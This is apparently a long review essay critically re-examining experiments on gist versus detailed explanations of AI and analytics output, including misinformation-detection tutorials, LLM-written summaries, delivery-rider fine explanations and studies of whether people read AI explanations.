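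The size of the improvement is very uncertain. The estimated gain of 1.01 points has a standard error of 0.43, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.9 points. This range is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to nearly tripling the original gap. The interaction accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings left unexplained by the separate effects of the link and the tutorial (partial eta squared = .04). The corresponding figure for the link itself was 24%.

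The tutorial also had no significant effect on the rating of any single link. With about 34 people in each of the six groups, the p-values, corrected for multiple comparisons, were .42 for the uncoordinated link, .67 for the possibly coordinated one and .70 for the definitely coordinated one. The interaction can still be significant because it combines changes in opposite directions. But we can't tell from these data whether the tutorial mainly made people more suspicious of coordinated links or less suspicious of the uncoordinated one.

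People who received only the detailed tutorial rated both the definitely coordinated link (p = .01) and the possibly coordinated link (p = .04) significantly higher than the uncoordinated one. Gleaves and Broniatowski conclude that the indicators "were not very helpful without an explanation of their gist". That seems too strong, because about half of the final gap in ratings was present without that explanation. However, we can't attribute that half to the detailed tutorial, because everyone received it.

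They also found that participants in both groups gave similar ratings to the definitely coordinated and possibly coordinated links, and they take this to support fuzzy-trace theory. According to the theory, people form a categorical gist, which would be the same for both links because both show some sign of a campaign. However, the tool's figures for the two links were also close, and the possibly coordinated link had the higher breakout score, so someone who weighed the exact figures carefully might also have rated them alike.

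It is also unclear whether the gist tutorial improved judgements of the possibly coordinated link. If the evidence is mixed, people should probably rate the statement that the link is part of a campaign near the middle of the scale. The group without the tutorial averaged 0.01, and the group with it averaged 0.44. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the tutorial may have made people sensibly suspicious, or it may have led them to treat "possibly" as "probably".

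### What the gist tutorial added

In the abstract, Gleaves and Broniatowski say they compared a gist version of the output with "the same information presented as verbatim quantitative metrics", but the gist group received more information. Both groups could see the tool's averages next to the figures for each link, but only the gist group read which direction of difference from the average was suspicious and why. The gist group's tutorial also mentioned accounts posting the same content at the same time, a sign of coordination that is not one of the three indicators.

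Suppose two people see that 11% of a link's tweets come from the most active 10% of users, compared with an average of 18%. The person with both tutorials knows that a high share suggests a campaign and that this share is low. The other person knows how the tool calculated 11%, but has to guess whether a low share is reassuring. That person may judge worse only because they lack a fact about how campaigns behave. The experiment can't separate the benefit of having that fact from the benefit of receiving it as a gist.

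A defender of the theory could answer that a gist includes background knowledge, because a tutorial that left out the connection between concentrated sharing and campaigns would not communicate what the figures mean. Gleaves and Broniatowski place the tutorials on a spectrum, with the gist tutorial helping people to put the output in context. That describes the intervention fairly, and which part of the tutorial helps may not matter to someone designing a tool. It matters for the theory, though, because almost any account of decision making predicts that people do better once they know which figures are suspicious.

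The gist group also had more to read. Gleaves and Broniatowski acknowledge that differences in length and reading time could have affected the results, but they could not measure reading time because a tutorial might sit open in a background tab. They point out that the gist group read the detailed tutorial as well, so fatigue can't explain why the other group did worse. However, people may judge better simply because they spend longer on the indicators and see each one discussed twice. A second tutorial of the same length without a gist would have tested this.

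Their statistical checks better address another explanation, that the gist tutorial merely helped people read the figures correctly. The interaction remained significant (p = .02) after they controlled for whether each participant had reported the three indicators correctly. It also remained significant (p = .02) when they controlled for numeracy, cognitive reflection and self-reported work experience, none of which differed significantly between the groups. So the benefit does not seem to come from people reading the numbers more accurately or from more skilled people happening to be assigned to one group.

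### What counted as the right answer

In the experiment, better judgement means closer agreement with Gleaves and Broniatowski's classification of the links. They based that classification on the same three indicators that the gist tutorial taught. Nobody had independently established who was behind the spread of each article. A participant who followed the tutorial perfectly would therefore score well even if the indicators were misleading.

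Chen and colleagues warn that the number of tweets per user can be a misleading sign of coordination. A link may have many tweets per user because real people are arguing and reply several times. A campaign can also hide by having each automated account tweet only once. The "not coordinated" link averaged exactly 1.00 tweets per user, which fits ordinary sharing but would also fit such a campaign.

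The designers treat an unusual figure as a reason to investigate. In one of their datasets, the link with the most tweets per user, an average of 2, led to a video claiming that 5G causes coronavirus. They read the replies and found several accounts repeatedly sending the video to selected users, but could not tell whether the account they describe in detail belonged to a person or a bot. The "definitely coordinated" link in the experiment averaged only 1.11 tweets per user, slightly above the medians of 1.06 and 1.07 that Chen and colleagues found for false news articles in their two datasets.

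The definitely coordinated link was a doubtful example even by the gist tutorial's standards. Gleaves and Broniatowski gave 18% as an example of a normal share of tweets from the most active users and 33% as an example of a suspicious share. The link's share was 19.51%, much closer to the normal example, which may be why people who had read the gist tutorial gave it an average rating of only 0.60, between neutral and slight agreement. The uncoordinated link was an easier case because all three of its figures were unremarkable.

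Strictly speaking, the gist tutorial brought people's judgements closer to what the tool's indicators suggested. This is an improvement if the indicators are right about these links, but it would be overreliance for any link they are wrong about.

Using only one link for each category adds to the problem. The definitely coordinated article was about Bill Gates and mandatory vaccination, while the uncoordinated one claimed that scientists had engineered the virus in a laboratory. If the first article sounded more like propaganda, people would rate it higher whatever the tool reported. Because the tutorials were randomly assigned, the articles alone can't account for the interaction. But the gist tutorial may have worked differently with these articles than with others, and three links are too few to find out.

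### Interpretability ratings and discernment

Gleaves and Broniatowski also asked whether people who found the tool interpretable were better at judging the links. They decided on this post hoc analysis after seeing other results, and people were not randomly assigned to find the tool interpretable. Still, this part of the experiment comes closest to testing whether a response to model output predicts a judgement.

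Across all three links, interpretability ratings were almost unrelated to coordination ratings (a correlation of −0.08), so people who found the tool's results clear were about as likely to suspect a campaign as people who didn't. This is unsurprising, because someone who understands the output should give one link a high coordination rating and another a low one.

The relation appears only when the links are separated. For the uncoordinated link, each additional point of interpretability went with a coordination rating 0.27 points lower. The regression gives the other two slopes as differences from this one, so they have to be added to it:

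- for the definitely coordinated link, −0.27 + 0.38 = +0.11;
- for the possibly coordinated link, −0.27 + 0.28 = +0.01.

The two differences are significant (p = .002 and p = .02), so people who found the tool more interpretable distinguished the links better. The association is fairly large. Among people without the gist tutorial, the predicted gap between the definitely coordinated and the uncoordinated link is about 0.4 points for someone one standard deviation below the average interpretability rating and about 1.7 points for someone one standard deviation above it. This 1.3-point difference is larger than the gist tutorial's estimated effect of 0.88 points in the same regression.

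Gleaves and Broniatowski write that people who found the tool more interpretable rated the uncoordinated link lower and the other two links higher. The slopes support only the first half of this claim. The slope for the possibly coordinated link is practically zero. The slope for the definitely coordinated link is +0.11, with a standard error of perhaps 0.09 if we treat the estimates for different links as independent, so it could easily be zero as well. Most of the better discernment came from lower ratings for the uncoordinated link. Each extra point of interpretability widened the gap between that link and the definitely coordinated one by 0.38 points, and the lower ratings account for 0.27 of those. They also account for 0.27 of the 0.28 points by which the gap from the possibly coordinated link widened.

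One explanation is that these people understood the output. The uncoordinated link's figures were clearly ordinary, so someone who understood them would confidently answer "no". The other two links had mixed or only slightly raised figures, so someone who understood those might well remain undecided.

Careless answering could produce the same pattern. Because half the items on each scale are negative, someone who clicks at random or agrees with everything tends to score near zero on interpretability and coordination. Attentive people who found the tool clear would score well above zero on interpretability. On coordination, they would score well below zero if they saw the uncoordinated link, but only slightly above zero if they saw one of the others. Mixing the two kinds of participant would give a clear negative slope for the uncoordinated link and almost flat slopes for the rest.

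Some participants seem to have been careless, even after the attention checks. On average, people reported only 76% of the three indicators correctly, although the tool displayed them. Those who got more right found the tool more interpretable (a correlation of .20). People who claimed more experience in data science got fewer right (−.56) and scored lower on numeracy (also −.56). Gleaves and Broniatowski suggest overconfidence, but people who rush through a paid survey and tick impressive-sounding answers would produce much the same correlations. The researchers controlled for correct reporting when they tested the gist tutorial, but not in the regression with interpretability.

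Another possibility is that participants who had reached a firm verdict concluded that the output must have made sense to them, since they rated the tool after judging the link. And because each person judged only one link, the experiment cannot measure how well any individual tells the links apart. It shows only that judgments differed more between links among people who gave the tool high interpretability ratings than among those who gave it low ratings.

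### Did the gist tutorial work by making the tool interpretable?

The data don't establish that the gist tutorial helped people make sense of the output, which would be a natural explanation for their improved judgements. People with the gist tutorial rated the tool 0.37 points more interpretable, but the difference was not significant (p = .11, confidence interval −0.09 to 0.83), though a modest effect remains possible.

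Even if the tutorial raised interpretability, this would explain little of its benefit. When Gleaves and Broniatowski added interpretability ratings to the regression, the tutorial's effect on the gap between the definitely coordinated and the uncoordinated link fell only from 1.01 to 0.88 points. They therefore describe the tutorial and interpretability as separate ways to improve judgement. Later researchers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from the experiment. For example, *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* cites it as showing that gist representations can support interpretability.

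Gleaves and Broniatowski propose another route, from numeracy through interpretability to discernment. People who scored higher on numeracy, and people more confident in their mathematical ability, did find the tool more interpretable. But the reported analyses don't test whether those people distinguished the links better. The analyses include numeracy only as a control, which shows whether numerate people gave higher or lower ratings overall. To test discernment, Gleaves and Broniatowski would have had to check whether numeracy changed the differences between links, as they did with interpretability. The proposed route therefore combines two separate associations, one between numeracy and interpretability and one between interpretability and discernment, and neither comes from random assignment.

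### Interpretability against explainability

Comparing how strongly interpretability and explainability ratings are associated with better judgement would help answer the question of gist against explanation. Gleaves and Broniatowski measured both ratings but report the analysis of discernment only for interpretability. They mention that the discovery scale, with items such as "The system provided me with new insight", gave similar results, so the association is less likely to be specific to making sense of the output. People who liked the tool, or who paid attention to it, may have scored higher on every scale.

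Explainability ratings correlated with interpretability ratings at .74, about as strongly as discovery ratings did (.73). Explainability ratings might have predicted discernment nearly as well, but the correlation doesn't establish this. Correcting for the reliabilities of the two scales raises the correlation to about .82.

This is very different from the correlation of .33 between the two factors in the pilot. The systems may explain part of the difference. In the pilot, people used software that built machine-learning models, and someone could easily understand a model's result without knowing how the software produced it. Information Tracer mostly counts posts and users. Once people know that a figure is the share of tweets from the most active users, they know both roughly how the tool produced it and part of what it means. The participants also differed, and the pilot was too small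 to give a precise estimate.

The results that seem to separate the interpretability and explainability scales are weak. Numeracy significantly predicted interpretability ratings (a coefficient of 1.03, p = .047) but not explainability ratings (0.55, p = .31). Confidence in one's mathematical ability also predicted interpretability (0.38, p = .009) but not explainability (0.24, p = .12). In each case, the two coefficients differ by no more than about one standard error, so the true effects could easily be the same.

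With 205 people, putting the interpretability and explainability ratings into one regression might not have separated their effects. When two predictors correlate at .74, the standard error of each grows by a factor of roughly 1.5. The estimate linking interpretability to a wider gap between the definitely coordinated and the uncoordinated link was 0.38, with a standard error of 0.12. With a standard error of 0.18, the same estimate would be only just significant, and it would probably shrink if explainability accounted for some of the same differences.

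### Judgements without a separate decision

Participants' responses to the eight statements about the link are the closest measure of gist endorsement, but the experiment used the average response as its outcome. Participants did not go on to report the link, withhold it from friends or choose it for further investigation, so the experiment could not test whether endorsement predicts such decisions.

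The experiment compared verbatim answers with gist judgements. People who reported a higher breakout score gave higher coordination ratings (a correlation of .21), as did people who reported a larger share of tweets from the most active users (.18). The average number of tweets per user had no significant relation to the ratings (.09). These correlations are small, and they show how closely people's judgements followed the figures they reported, some of which were wrong. They can't show whether a gist or a figure better predicts what someone does, because the gist judgement is the outcome in this comparison.

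The statements also differ in how far they go beyond the output. The statement that the link shows evidence of coordinated posting is fairly close to what the indicators measure, while the statement that it is part of a misinformation campaign is a conclusion about who is behind the posts and why. Other statements concern bots, although people can coordinate without automation. Someone could reasonably agree that a link shows signs of coordination but doubt that bots are spreading it, and averaging their answers would make them appear undecided.

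## Do people decide better from a gist than from details in other tasks?

In the misinformation experiment, participants who got the gist tutorial also got the detailed one. Other experiments replace a detailed or technical text with one meant to be easier to use. Like the misinformation experiment, they compare what people are shown, so they provide little evidence about whether endorsing a gist predicts decisions. But they can show whether people decide better when they get the meaning of information instead of its details.

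A shorter text does not necessarily state a gist. If someone cuts a 300-word report on how an article spread to "the most active 10% of accounts made 52.37% of the shares", the reader still has to work out whether the figure is a bad sign. The same is true of a plainer version, such as "one in ten accounts made over half of the shares". "A few accounts made far more of the shares than is normal, so this may be a campaign" is the longest of the three sentences and the only one that states a gist. If people judged better with that sentence than with the full report, the reason could be its meaning, its plain wording or its brevity. To isolate the effect of meaning, an experimenter would have to compare texts that are about equally long and equally plain.

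### Summaries of people's own notes

Kexin Quan and Jessie Chin compared gist with detail most directly, in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*. Their participants chose between two options, such as two flats, after clicking to reveal information one piece at a time. Two groups could type in notes on what they had found and ask SERA, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to summarise them. One of these groups received gist summaries and the other received verbatim summaries. A third group had no assistant.

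In one of Quan and Chin's examples, the notes describe two blocks of flats, Greenwood and Lakeside. The verbatim summary is a list with entries such as "$1350/month rent + $150/month amenities (gym, internet)". The gist summary contains no figures and presents Lakeside as cheaper and Greenwood as better for amenities, security and being near campus. The gist summary is shorter here, at about 40 words against 60, but it is longer in the examples that Quan and Chin put in their prompts to show the model what to write, at about 45 words against 30. So the gist summaries were not just shortened versions of the verbatim ones.

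The two kinds of summary could also differ in which facts they kept. The notes on Greenwood mentioned secure entry and cameras, and safety was one of the fictional tenant's three priorities, but only the gist summary included security. Gist summaries could mislead, too. The example in the gist prompt recommends Apartment A to people who value affordability, amenities and a short trip to school, although A costs $1,500 a month with fees and B costs $1,300. Only someone with the verbatim list could add up the figures and notice this.

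Quan and Chin also varied how predictable the order of useful information was. In one sequence, the pieces appeared in decreasing order of importance. In another, importance rose a little, fell, and then rose to its peak, so people who stopped after the first rise missed the best information. In the third, the order was random. Every participant made one choice with each sequence.

They ran two experiments with 54 people each. In the first, participants chose a flat, a stock and a medicine online, with 22 people in the gist group, 15 in the verbatim group and 17 without the assistant. For the main experiment, they recruited mostly students and graduates through a university mailing list and watched them by screen sharing. The 18 people in each group chose a pet, a home device and a space-tourism trip, and spent points to reveal each piece of information.

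### Accuracy

A choice counted as accurate if it was the option with the better overall score, which depended on how important each piece of information was. The researchers set these importance values themselves and, for the first experiment, checked them against ratings from 29 other people. Accuracy therefore means choosing the flat or pet that others would consider better.

In the first experiment, people with the assistant chose more accurately than people without it, mainly when the information came in random order. Quan and Chin found no significant overall difference in accuracy between gist and verbatim summaries.

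In the main experiment, the assistant raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points (p < .05), and the gist and verbatim groups differed by only 1 point overall. The approximate accuracy of each group follows from the regression coefficients, if each coefficient is a difference between averages, as the standard errors suggest:

| Order of information | No assistant | Verbatim summaries | Gist summaries |
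|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27% | 55% | 77% |
| Ordered (average of both sequences) | 72% | 86% | 73% |

Quan and Chin emphasise that gist summaries helped most when the order was random. But by the same coefficients, the verbatim group was about 12 points ahead when the order was not random. Neither gap is convincing alone. The 22-point lead for gist is about 14 accurate choices out of 18 against 10 out of 18, which could easily be chance. The significant result is the interaction between kind of summary and order (t = −2.10).

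Only the main experiment found that interaction. In the first experiment, the kind of summary interacted significantly with the difference between the two ordered sequences (t = −2.50), but this did not recur in the main experiment (t = 0.72). Because the samples were small and each experiment found a different interaction, the results could plausibly be due to chance.

The evidence that having the assistant helped people is stronger, but it doesn't show that gist was the reason. In the main experiment, people with SERA asked for only about 1.6 summaries per choice, and they also watched a tutorial video and did a practice session. In both experiments, they could write notes, and after each summary SERA asked them about their priorities or what they still needed to know. The tutorial, practice, notes, or questions could have improved their choices.

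### Confidence, search and stopping

In the main experiment, people with gist summaries were more confident than people with verbatim summaries, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (p < .05), though the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Quan and Chin also write that having the assistant made people more confident than not having it, but they give no coefficient for that comparison.

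People with the assistant revealed about 9.4 more pieces of information per choice than people without it (p < .001). They lost 3 points for each piece, so the extra searching took away about 28 points per choice. An accurate choice earned 50 points, so an 18-percentage-point rise in accuracy was worth 9 points on average (0.18 × 50), and even the rise of about 39 percentage points in the random sequence was worth only 19 or 20. Participants could also earn bonus points for identifying the most valuable pieces, which may have made up some of the difference. Apart from any such bonus, the assistant led people to better choices, but they lost more points on the extra searching than they gained from the added accuracy. Quan and Chin report no significant difference in the amount of search between gist and verbatim summaries.

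Quan and Chin suggest that gist summaries helped people stop at the right time, but they call this a descriptive pattern because the differences were not significant. For two of the sequences, they defined an optimal range for the number of pieces to reveal. In the first experiment, on the sequence with an early false peak, 7 of the 22 people in the gist group stopped within the range, compared with 1 of the 15 in the verbatim group (p = .15). The pattern almost disappeared in the main experiment, where 44.4% of choices in the gist group and 41.7% in the verbatim group fell within the range (p = .88). On the false-peak sequence, half the choices in each group did. Quan and Chin claim in the heading for these results that gist went with less oversampling "under randomized sequences", but they defined no optimal range for the random sequence, so they could not have tested this.

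The clearest difference between the two kinds of summary was in how people searched. Early in the main experiment's tasks, people with verbatim summaries compared the options systematically in 31% of cases, compared with 11% for people with gist summaries. People with gist summaries switched back and forth without a clear pattern in 20% of cases, compared with 2% for people with verbatim summaries. The p-value is below .001, but the test treats each person's three choices as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

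Participants' comments fit this difference. People with gist summaries often said they stopped when "the summary made sense", while people with verbatim summaries said they kept going until they had read everything. Stopping then saves effort if the gist summary is right, but if it recommends the more expensive flat to someone who wants to save money, that person may stop before finding the mistake.

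### Plain-English fund summaries

Zihan Gong and Sebastian Müller of the Technical University of Munich tested plain wording in two online experiments on investment funds, published in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *How AI-generated plain English changes investor interest in mutual funds*. American funds have to publish a summary prospectus covering their strategy, risks and fees. It is supposed to be in plain English but often contains terms such as "leverage" and "beta". Gong and Müller collected 60 of these prospectuses and had GPT-4 write two 300-word versions of each, one for readers with no financial background and one for experienced investors.

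In the first experiment, 305 private investors each read an easy version for one fund and a hard version for another. The hard versions were deliberately complex, which may have exaggerated the difference. So in the second and main experiment, with 314 participants, Gong and Müller replaced the hard versions with summaries that kept the professional terms of the original prospectus but matched the easy versions in length and structure.

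Participants rated the easy versions about 11% higher on a score that combined readability, understandability and comprehensiveness, and were 10% more likely to say they would invest. Neither version was shorter, so brevity can't explain the result. But the easy version was not necessarily a gist, because a summary can replace "beta" with "how strongly the fund moves with the market" without saying whether the fund is too risky for someone who will need the money next year.

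The comprehension result also comes from self-ratings, which can't reveal misunderstandings. Gong and Müller gave participants a ten-question test, but it measured general knowledge of financial topics such as inflation and diversification. Novices and knowledgeable investors responded to the easier text in much the same way.

Greater willingness to invest is not evidence of better decisions, because some funds are bad investments. Suppose that half of the funds are good and half are poor, and that people who read the professional terms are willing to invest in 40% of each. If plain English raises both figures to 44%, people are 10% more willing to invest but still can't tell good funds from poor ones. If it instead raises the figure for good funds to 50% and lowers the figure for poor ones to 38%, average willingness is also 44%, but people have become better at telling the funds apart.

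Investors' returns are closer to a measure of decision quality. MIT News, citing TechCrunch, describes a study in which investors who used GPT-4o summaries of companies' earnings calls had higher returns than investors who did not. Experienced investors received more technical summaries and novices received simpler ones. Because the study compared having these summaries with having none, the higher returns don't show that a simple summary works better than a technical one.

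Simplifying an already simple text may change little. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) reports an experiment with 133 patients at a hospital in Split, Croatia. Each read about exercise during treatment and about psychological support, either in plain-language summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, or in versions written by ChatGPT. The two groups did not differ significantly overall in their intention to follow the advice, comprehension, trust, clarity or confidence in their decision. A further analysis, which the researchers decided on afterwards, supported equivalence for all of these except confidence. Confidence was significantly higher with ChatGPT's summary on psychological support. Both versions were in plain language, so the study did not test the effect of replacing details with a gist.

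### Explaining a fine to delivery riders

Detailed explanations may work less well when a system combines several kinds of information. Yang, Lu and Cooke (2026), in *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, tested this with 1,107 riders for a large food-delivery platform in China. The riders considered a case in which an AI system fined a rider and explained why. According to the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, the explanations differed in two ways:

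- A factual explanation stated what had happened, for example that the delivery was three minutes late and the rules required a fine. A counterfactual explanation described how the rider could have avoided the fine, by taking only orders that he could deliver on time.
- A local explanation was about the particular delivery, for example that it was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late. A global explanation gave the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines.

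Riders accepted the fine more readily when the explanation was counterfactual rather than factual, and when it was local rather than global. Combining the two reduced these benefits. Yang and colleagues attribute this to cognitive load, the mental effort of processing information. In Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026), Lu says that examining the reason for a penalty while imagining an alternative takes riders more effort than the information is worth.

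The abstract says only that combining local and counterfactual explanations reduced their positive effects, which leaves open whether the combination was better or worse than either alone. Suppose acceptance averages 4.0 with a global, factual explanation, and 4.5 with one that is either local or counterfactual, but not both. If the two benefits simply added up, an explanation that was both would score 5.0. A score of 4.7 would fit the abstract, even though the combination would still be the best of the four. A score of 3.8 would also fit, and would make the combination the worst. The press accounts go further, with Dong-A Ilbo describing riders as resisting the decision when they received both.

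A drop could also have other causes. For example, someone who reads exactly how late he was and then what he should have done may feel blamed, even if he easily follows the explanation. A follow-up study with a simplified scenario found the same effects, so the complexity of the original scenario is unlikely to have caused them.

The study does not compare gist with detail, and none of its four explanations was simply a shorter version of another. The counterfactual explanation comes closest to a gist intervention, because a rider can learn from it what to do next time. But the local explanation also raised acceptance, and it was exact to the second, which made it more precise than the general rule. Riders seem to have valued practical meaning and exact detail, at least when each was given separately.

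The researchers' own illustration, in *When AI Becomes Your Boss* (Journal of Management Studies), makes the case for gist look stronger than the experiment does. It contrasts two messages to a rider whose rating has fallen. The first refers to a 15% increase in "latency" relative to the global average and a deviation from "the optimal algorithm". The second tells him to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The second is more useful to someone riding through traffic, but the messages also differ in length and jargon, and either could account for much of the contrast. The first message is also local and factual, so it does not illustrate the combination that caused trouble in the experiment. The second is closer to that combination because it addresses the rider's own case and tells him what to change.

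Acceptance, like willingness to invest, is not always the right response. If the platform's clock was wrong, the rider should dispute the fine, and an explanation that leads him to accept it harms him. The exact figure of 3 minutes and 15 seconds could then be more useful than the advice on how to avoid fines, because he can check it against the time on his phone.

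## Do people read the full explanation?

People who receive an explanation don't always read it. An experiment that gives some participants an explanation measures the average effect of offering it, whether or not they read it. This puts explanations at a further disadvantage in any comparison with gist endorsement, because a participant counts as having received an explanation even if it was on the screen for only two seconds. If receiving an explanation predicts decisions poorly, the explanation may have been useless, or few participants may have read it.

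The studies in this section compared what people were offered with what they looked at, and sometimes with what they then decided. None of them measured gist endorsement.

### A hidden instruction

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) began as a study of how the presentation of explanations affects trust in an AI system. The researchers assumed that participants would read the explanations, and changed the subject of the paper when the data suggested otherwise.

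Their participants predicted whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits, family background and debts. In each of 15 cases, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people recruited online. Of these, 72 saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which facts had counted for or against graduation, shown as coloured highlighting in the table (74 people), a bar chart (63) or text (74).

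Spillner and colleagues report that in 44.8% of cases participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The example they print of a text explanation is about 270 words long and would take most people about a minute to read. Half of all final decisions took less than 5.9 seconds, but that median includes people who had no explanation to read, and people given a text took about four times as long as those given none. Someone who skimmed the example could easily miss a sentence near the end saying that the student's being male counts slightly against him, which is the kind of thing explanations are supposed to help people notice.

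In the second round of the study, which tested the bar charts and the texts, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations. The instruction was to choose the wrong answer, which contradicted both the student's data and the AI's suggestion. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow it, although they had all passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire.

However, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice in all of these trials, and the case was the easiest of the 15. People had little reason to read why the AI agreed with them about an easy case. Throughout the study, they took 54% as long over the final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The 87% therefore doesn't show how many people ignore explanations in general, and the share would probably be lower when the AI disagrees with them.

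Failing the test also doesn't prove that someone skipped the explanation. A participant might have read the instruction, taken it for a mistake and given the obviously right answer. Another might have read most of the text and missed one sentence.

The participants don't seem to have clicked at random. First choices made in under two seconds were right 65.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People tend to answer easy cases quickly, which may hide some carelessness, but Spillner and colleagues reasonably conclude that many participants took the task seriously without reading the explanations in detail.

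When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching (the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) were 6.5 times as high for people who saw a text explanation, and 4.9 times as high for people who saw a bar chart, as for people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the confidence interval for the text explanation runs from about 2 to 22. Highlighting showed the same information as the text and the bar chart but had no significant effect.

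The time that people took over the final decision was not significantly related to switching in the same analysis, so the analysis doesn't show that the texts persuaded people because they spent longer reading them. Some people may have been persuaded by the arguments in the text, and others by seeing how much the AI had written. Spillner and colleagues raise the second possibility from their own experience of seeing that a chatbot has given a source and not checking what the source says.

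### Choosing not to see an explanation

The students' explanations appeared whether or not anyone wanted them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan studied what happens when people have to ask for one. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and some of their decisions determined who received real loans of $10,000. Each participant considered two unemployed applicants. An AI had classed one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk applicant, or override it and approve both. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that there were 2,512 participants and that the predicted chance of default was below 10% for the low-risk applicant and above 90% for the high-risk one.

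Chan randomly assigned participants to receive either a fixed bonus or one that depended on whether the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, the fixed bonus was $0.50 and the repayment bonus was $1.00.

In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction and less likely to ask for the explanation than people with a fixed bonus. In one condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often.

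The content of the explanation seems to have been the reason. An explanation could reveal that the AI had counted an applicant's race or gender against them, and participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI. Participants hoping for the repayment bonus could avoid that conflict by not looking. When Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. His preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes the replacement as whether a phone number was odd or even.

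Chan assigned the bonuses at random, so we can conclude that the repayment bonus caused the extra avoidance. But it can't account for most of the avoidance. About 55% of people skipped the explanation, and the gap between the groups was only 10 points, so many people skipped it without a financial reason to do so.

Some people may skip explanations because they don't see how one would help. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay for an explanation of why an AI had labelled a loan "high risk". The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and the explanation would reveal whether the label was due to that gap. Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the label was probably too pessimistic if it was due to the gap, and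 should be taken more seriously if it was due to something else. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan took them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

Some of the 45% who chose to see the explanation may have only skimmed it, as many participants in the student study seem to have done. If so, fewer than 45% read it.

### When most people do look

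People looked much more often in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The 208 participants considered eight claims, including the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, and then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw a written explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The third group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty. Everyone could click to reveal the two documents the AI had used as evidence.

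64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where the AI provided links to external web pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Warren and colleagues suggest that opening a box on the same screen takes less effort than following a link. The task probably also encouraged people to open the documents, since they had been asked to check claims and looking at the evidence is an obvious way to do that.

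The 64% figure is for evidence, though, and participants could see the explanations without clicking. In pilot sessions, where participants thought aloud, they often focused on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. Warren and colleagues had first asked whether each claim was true or false. To make people consider the AI's output, they changed the question to whether to use its verdict and added a limit of five minutes per claim.

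People also opened less of the evidence when they were offered an explanation. In the group without a written explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 57% of those offered explanations of the verdict and 55% of those offered explanations of uncertainty. People were assigned to groups at random, so the explanations must have caused most of this difference. Warren and colleagues think that an explanation often told people enough to decide. Some people may also have felt reassured by the presence of an explanation and looked no further.

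Asking participants what they used does not establish whether they read the full explanation. Those given written explanations said they based about 60% of their decisions on the explanation. But people in the third group said the same of 34% of their decisions, even though their "explanation" only repeated the verdict and certainty already on the screen.

### Comparing those who look with those who don't

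*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the experiment's authors, includes a later analysis of the same experiment. Participants followed the AI in 50% of trials where they said they had used the evidence and in 64% of trials where they said they had not. Reading the evidence may have caused this difference by exposing the AI's mistakes, since the AI was wrong about four of the eight claims. But participants chose when to use the evidence, so the same gap could have appeared even if the evidence had no effect on anyone.

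One reason is that the people who read the evidence more often can be the ones who trust the AI less. Suppose trusting participants complete 100 trials and follow the AI in 70% of them, while sceptical participants complete another 100 and follow it in 40%, whether or not they read the evidence. The trusting participants read the evidence in 50 trials and the sceptical ones in 90. People then follow the AI in 71 of the 140 trials where they read the evidence (35 trusting and 36 sceptical), or 51%, and in 39 of the 60 trials where they don't (35 and 4), or 65%. These invented figures nearly reproduce Sun's result, although reading the evidence has no effect on anyone's decisions in the example.

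The data offer some support for this explanation. People who trusted the AI less said they used the evidence more often (a correlation of −.29), and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The relationship between trust and following the AI is less clear. Warren and colleagues report a correlation of .43 across all participants but negative correlations in each of the three groups. The groups had similar averages on both measures, so it is very unlikely that all these results are right. The participants' comments fit the positive correlation better.

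The same person may also open the evidence on some occasions and not on others. Participants followed the AI in 63% of cases when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low. A verdict with 31% certainty might make someone both open the evidence and hesitate to use the verdict, whatever the evidence contains. Participants also reported what they had used only after deciding, so someone who had just chosen to do more research may have been more inclined to say they did so because of the evidence.

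### From the offer to the readers

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who is offered an explanation, then comparing everyone who was offered one with everyone who wasn't. The group offered an explanation includes many people who never read it, so the comparison may understate the effect on those who did.

Suppose 1,000 people receive advice from an AI, and a random half of them also get a button that opens a full explanation. Of the 500 people with the button, 100 read the explanation. In that group of 500, 280 people (56%) follow the advice, compared with 300 (60%) in the group without the button. Offering the explanation therefore reduced reliance by 4 percentage points.

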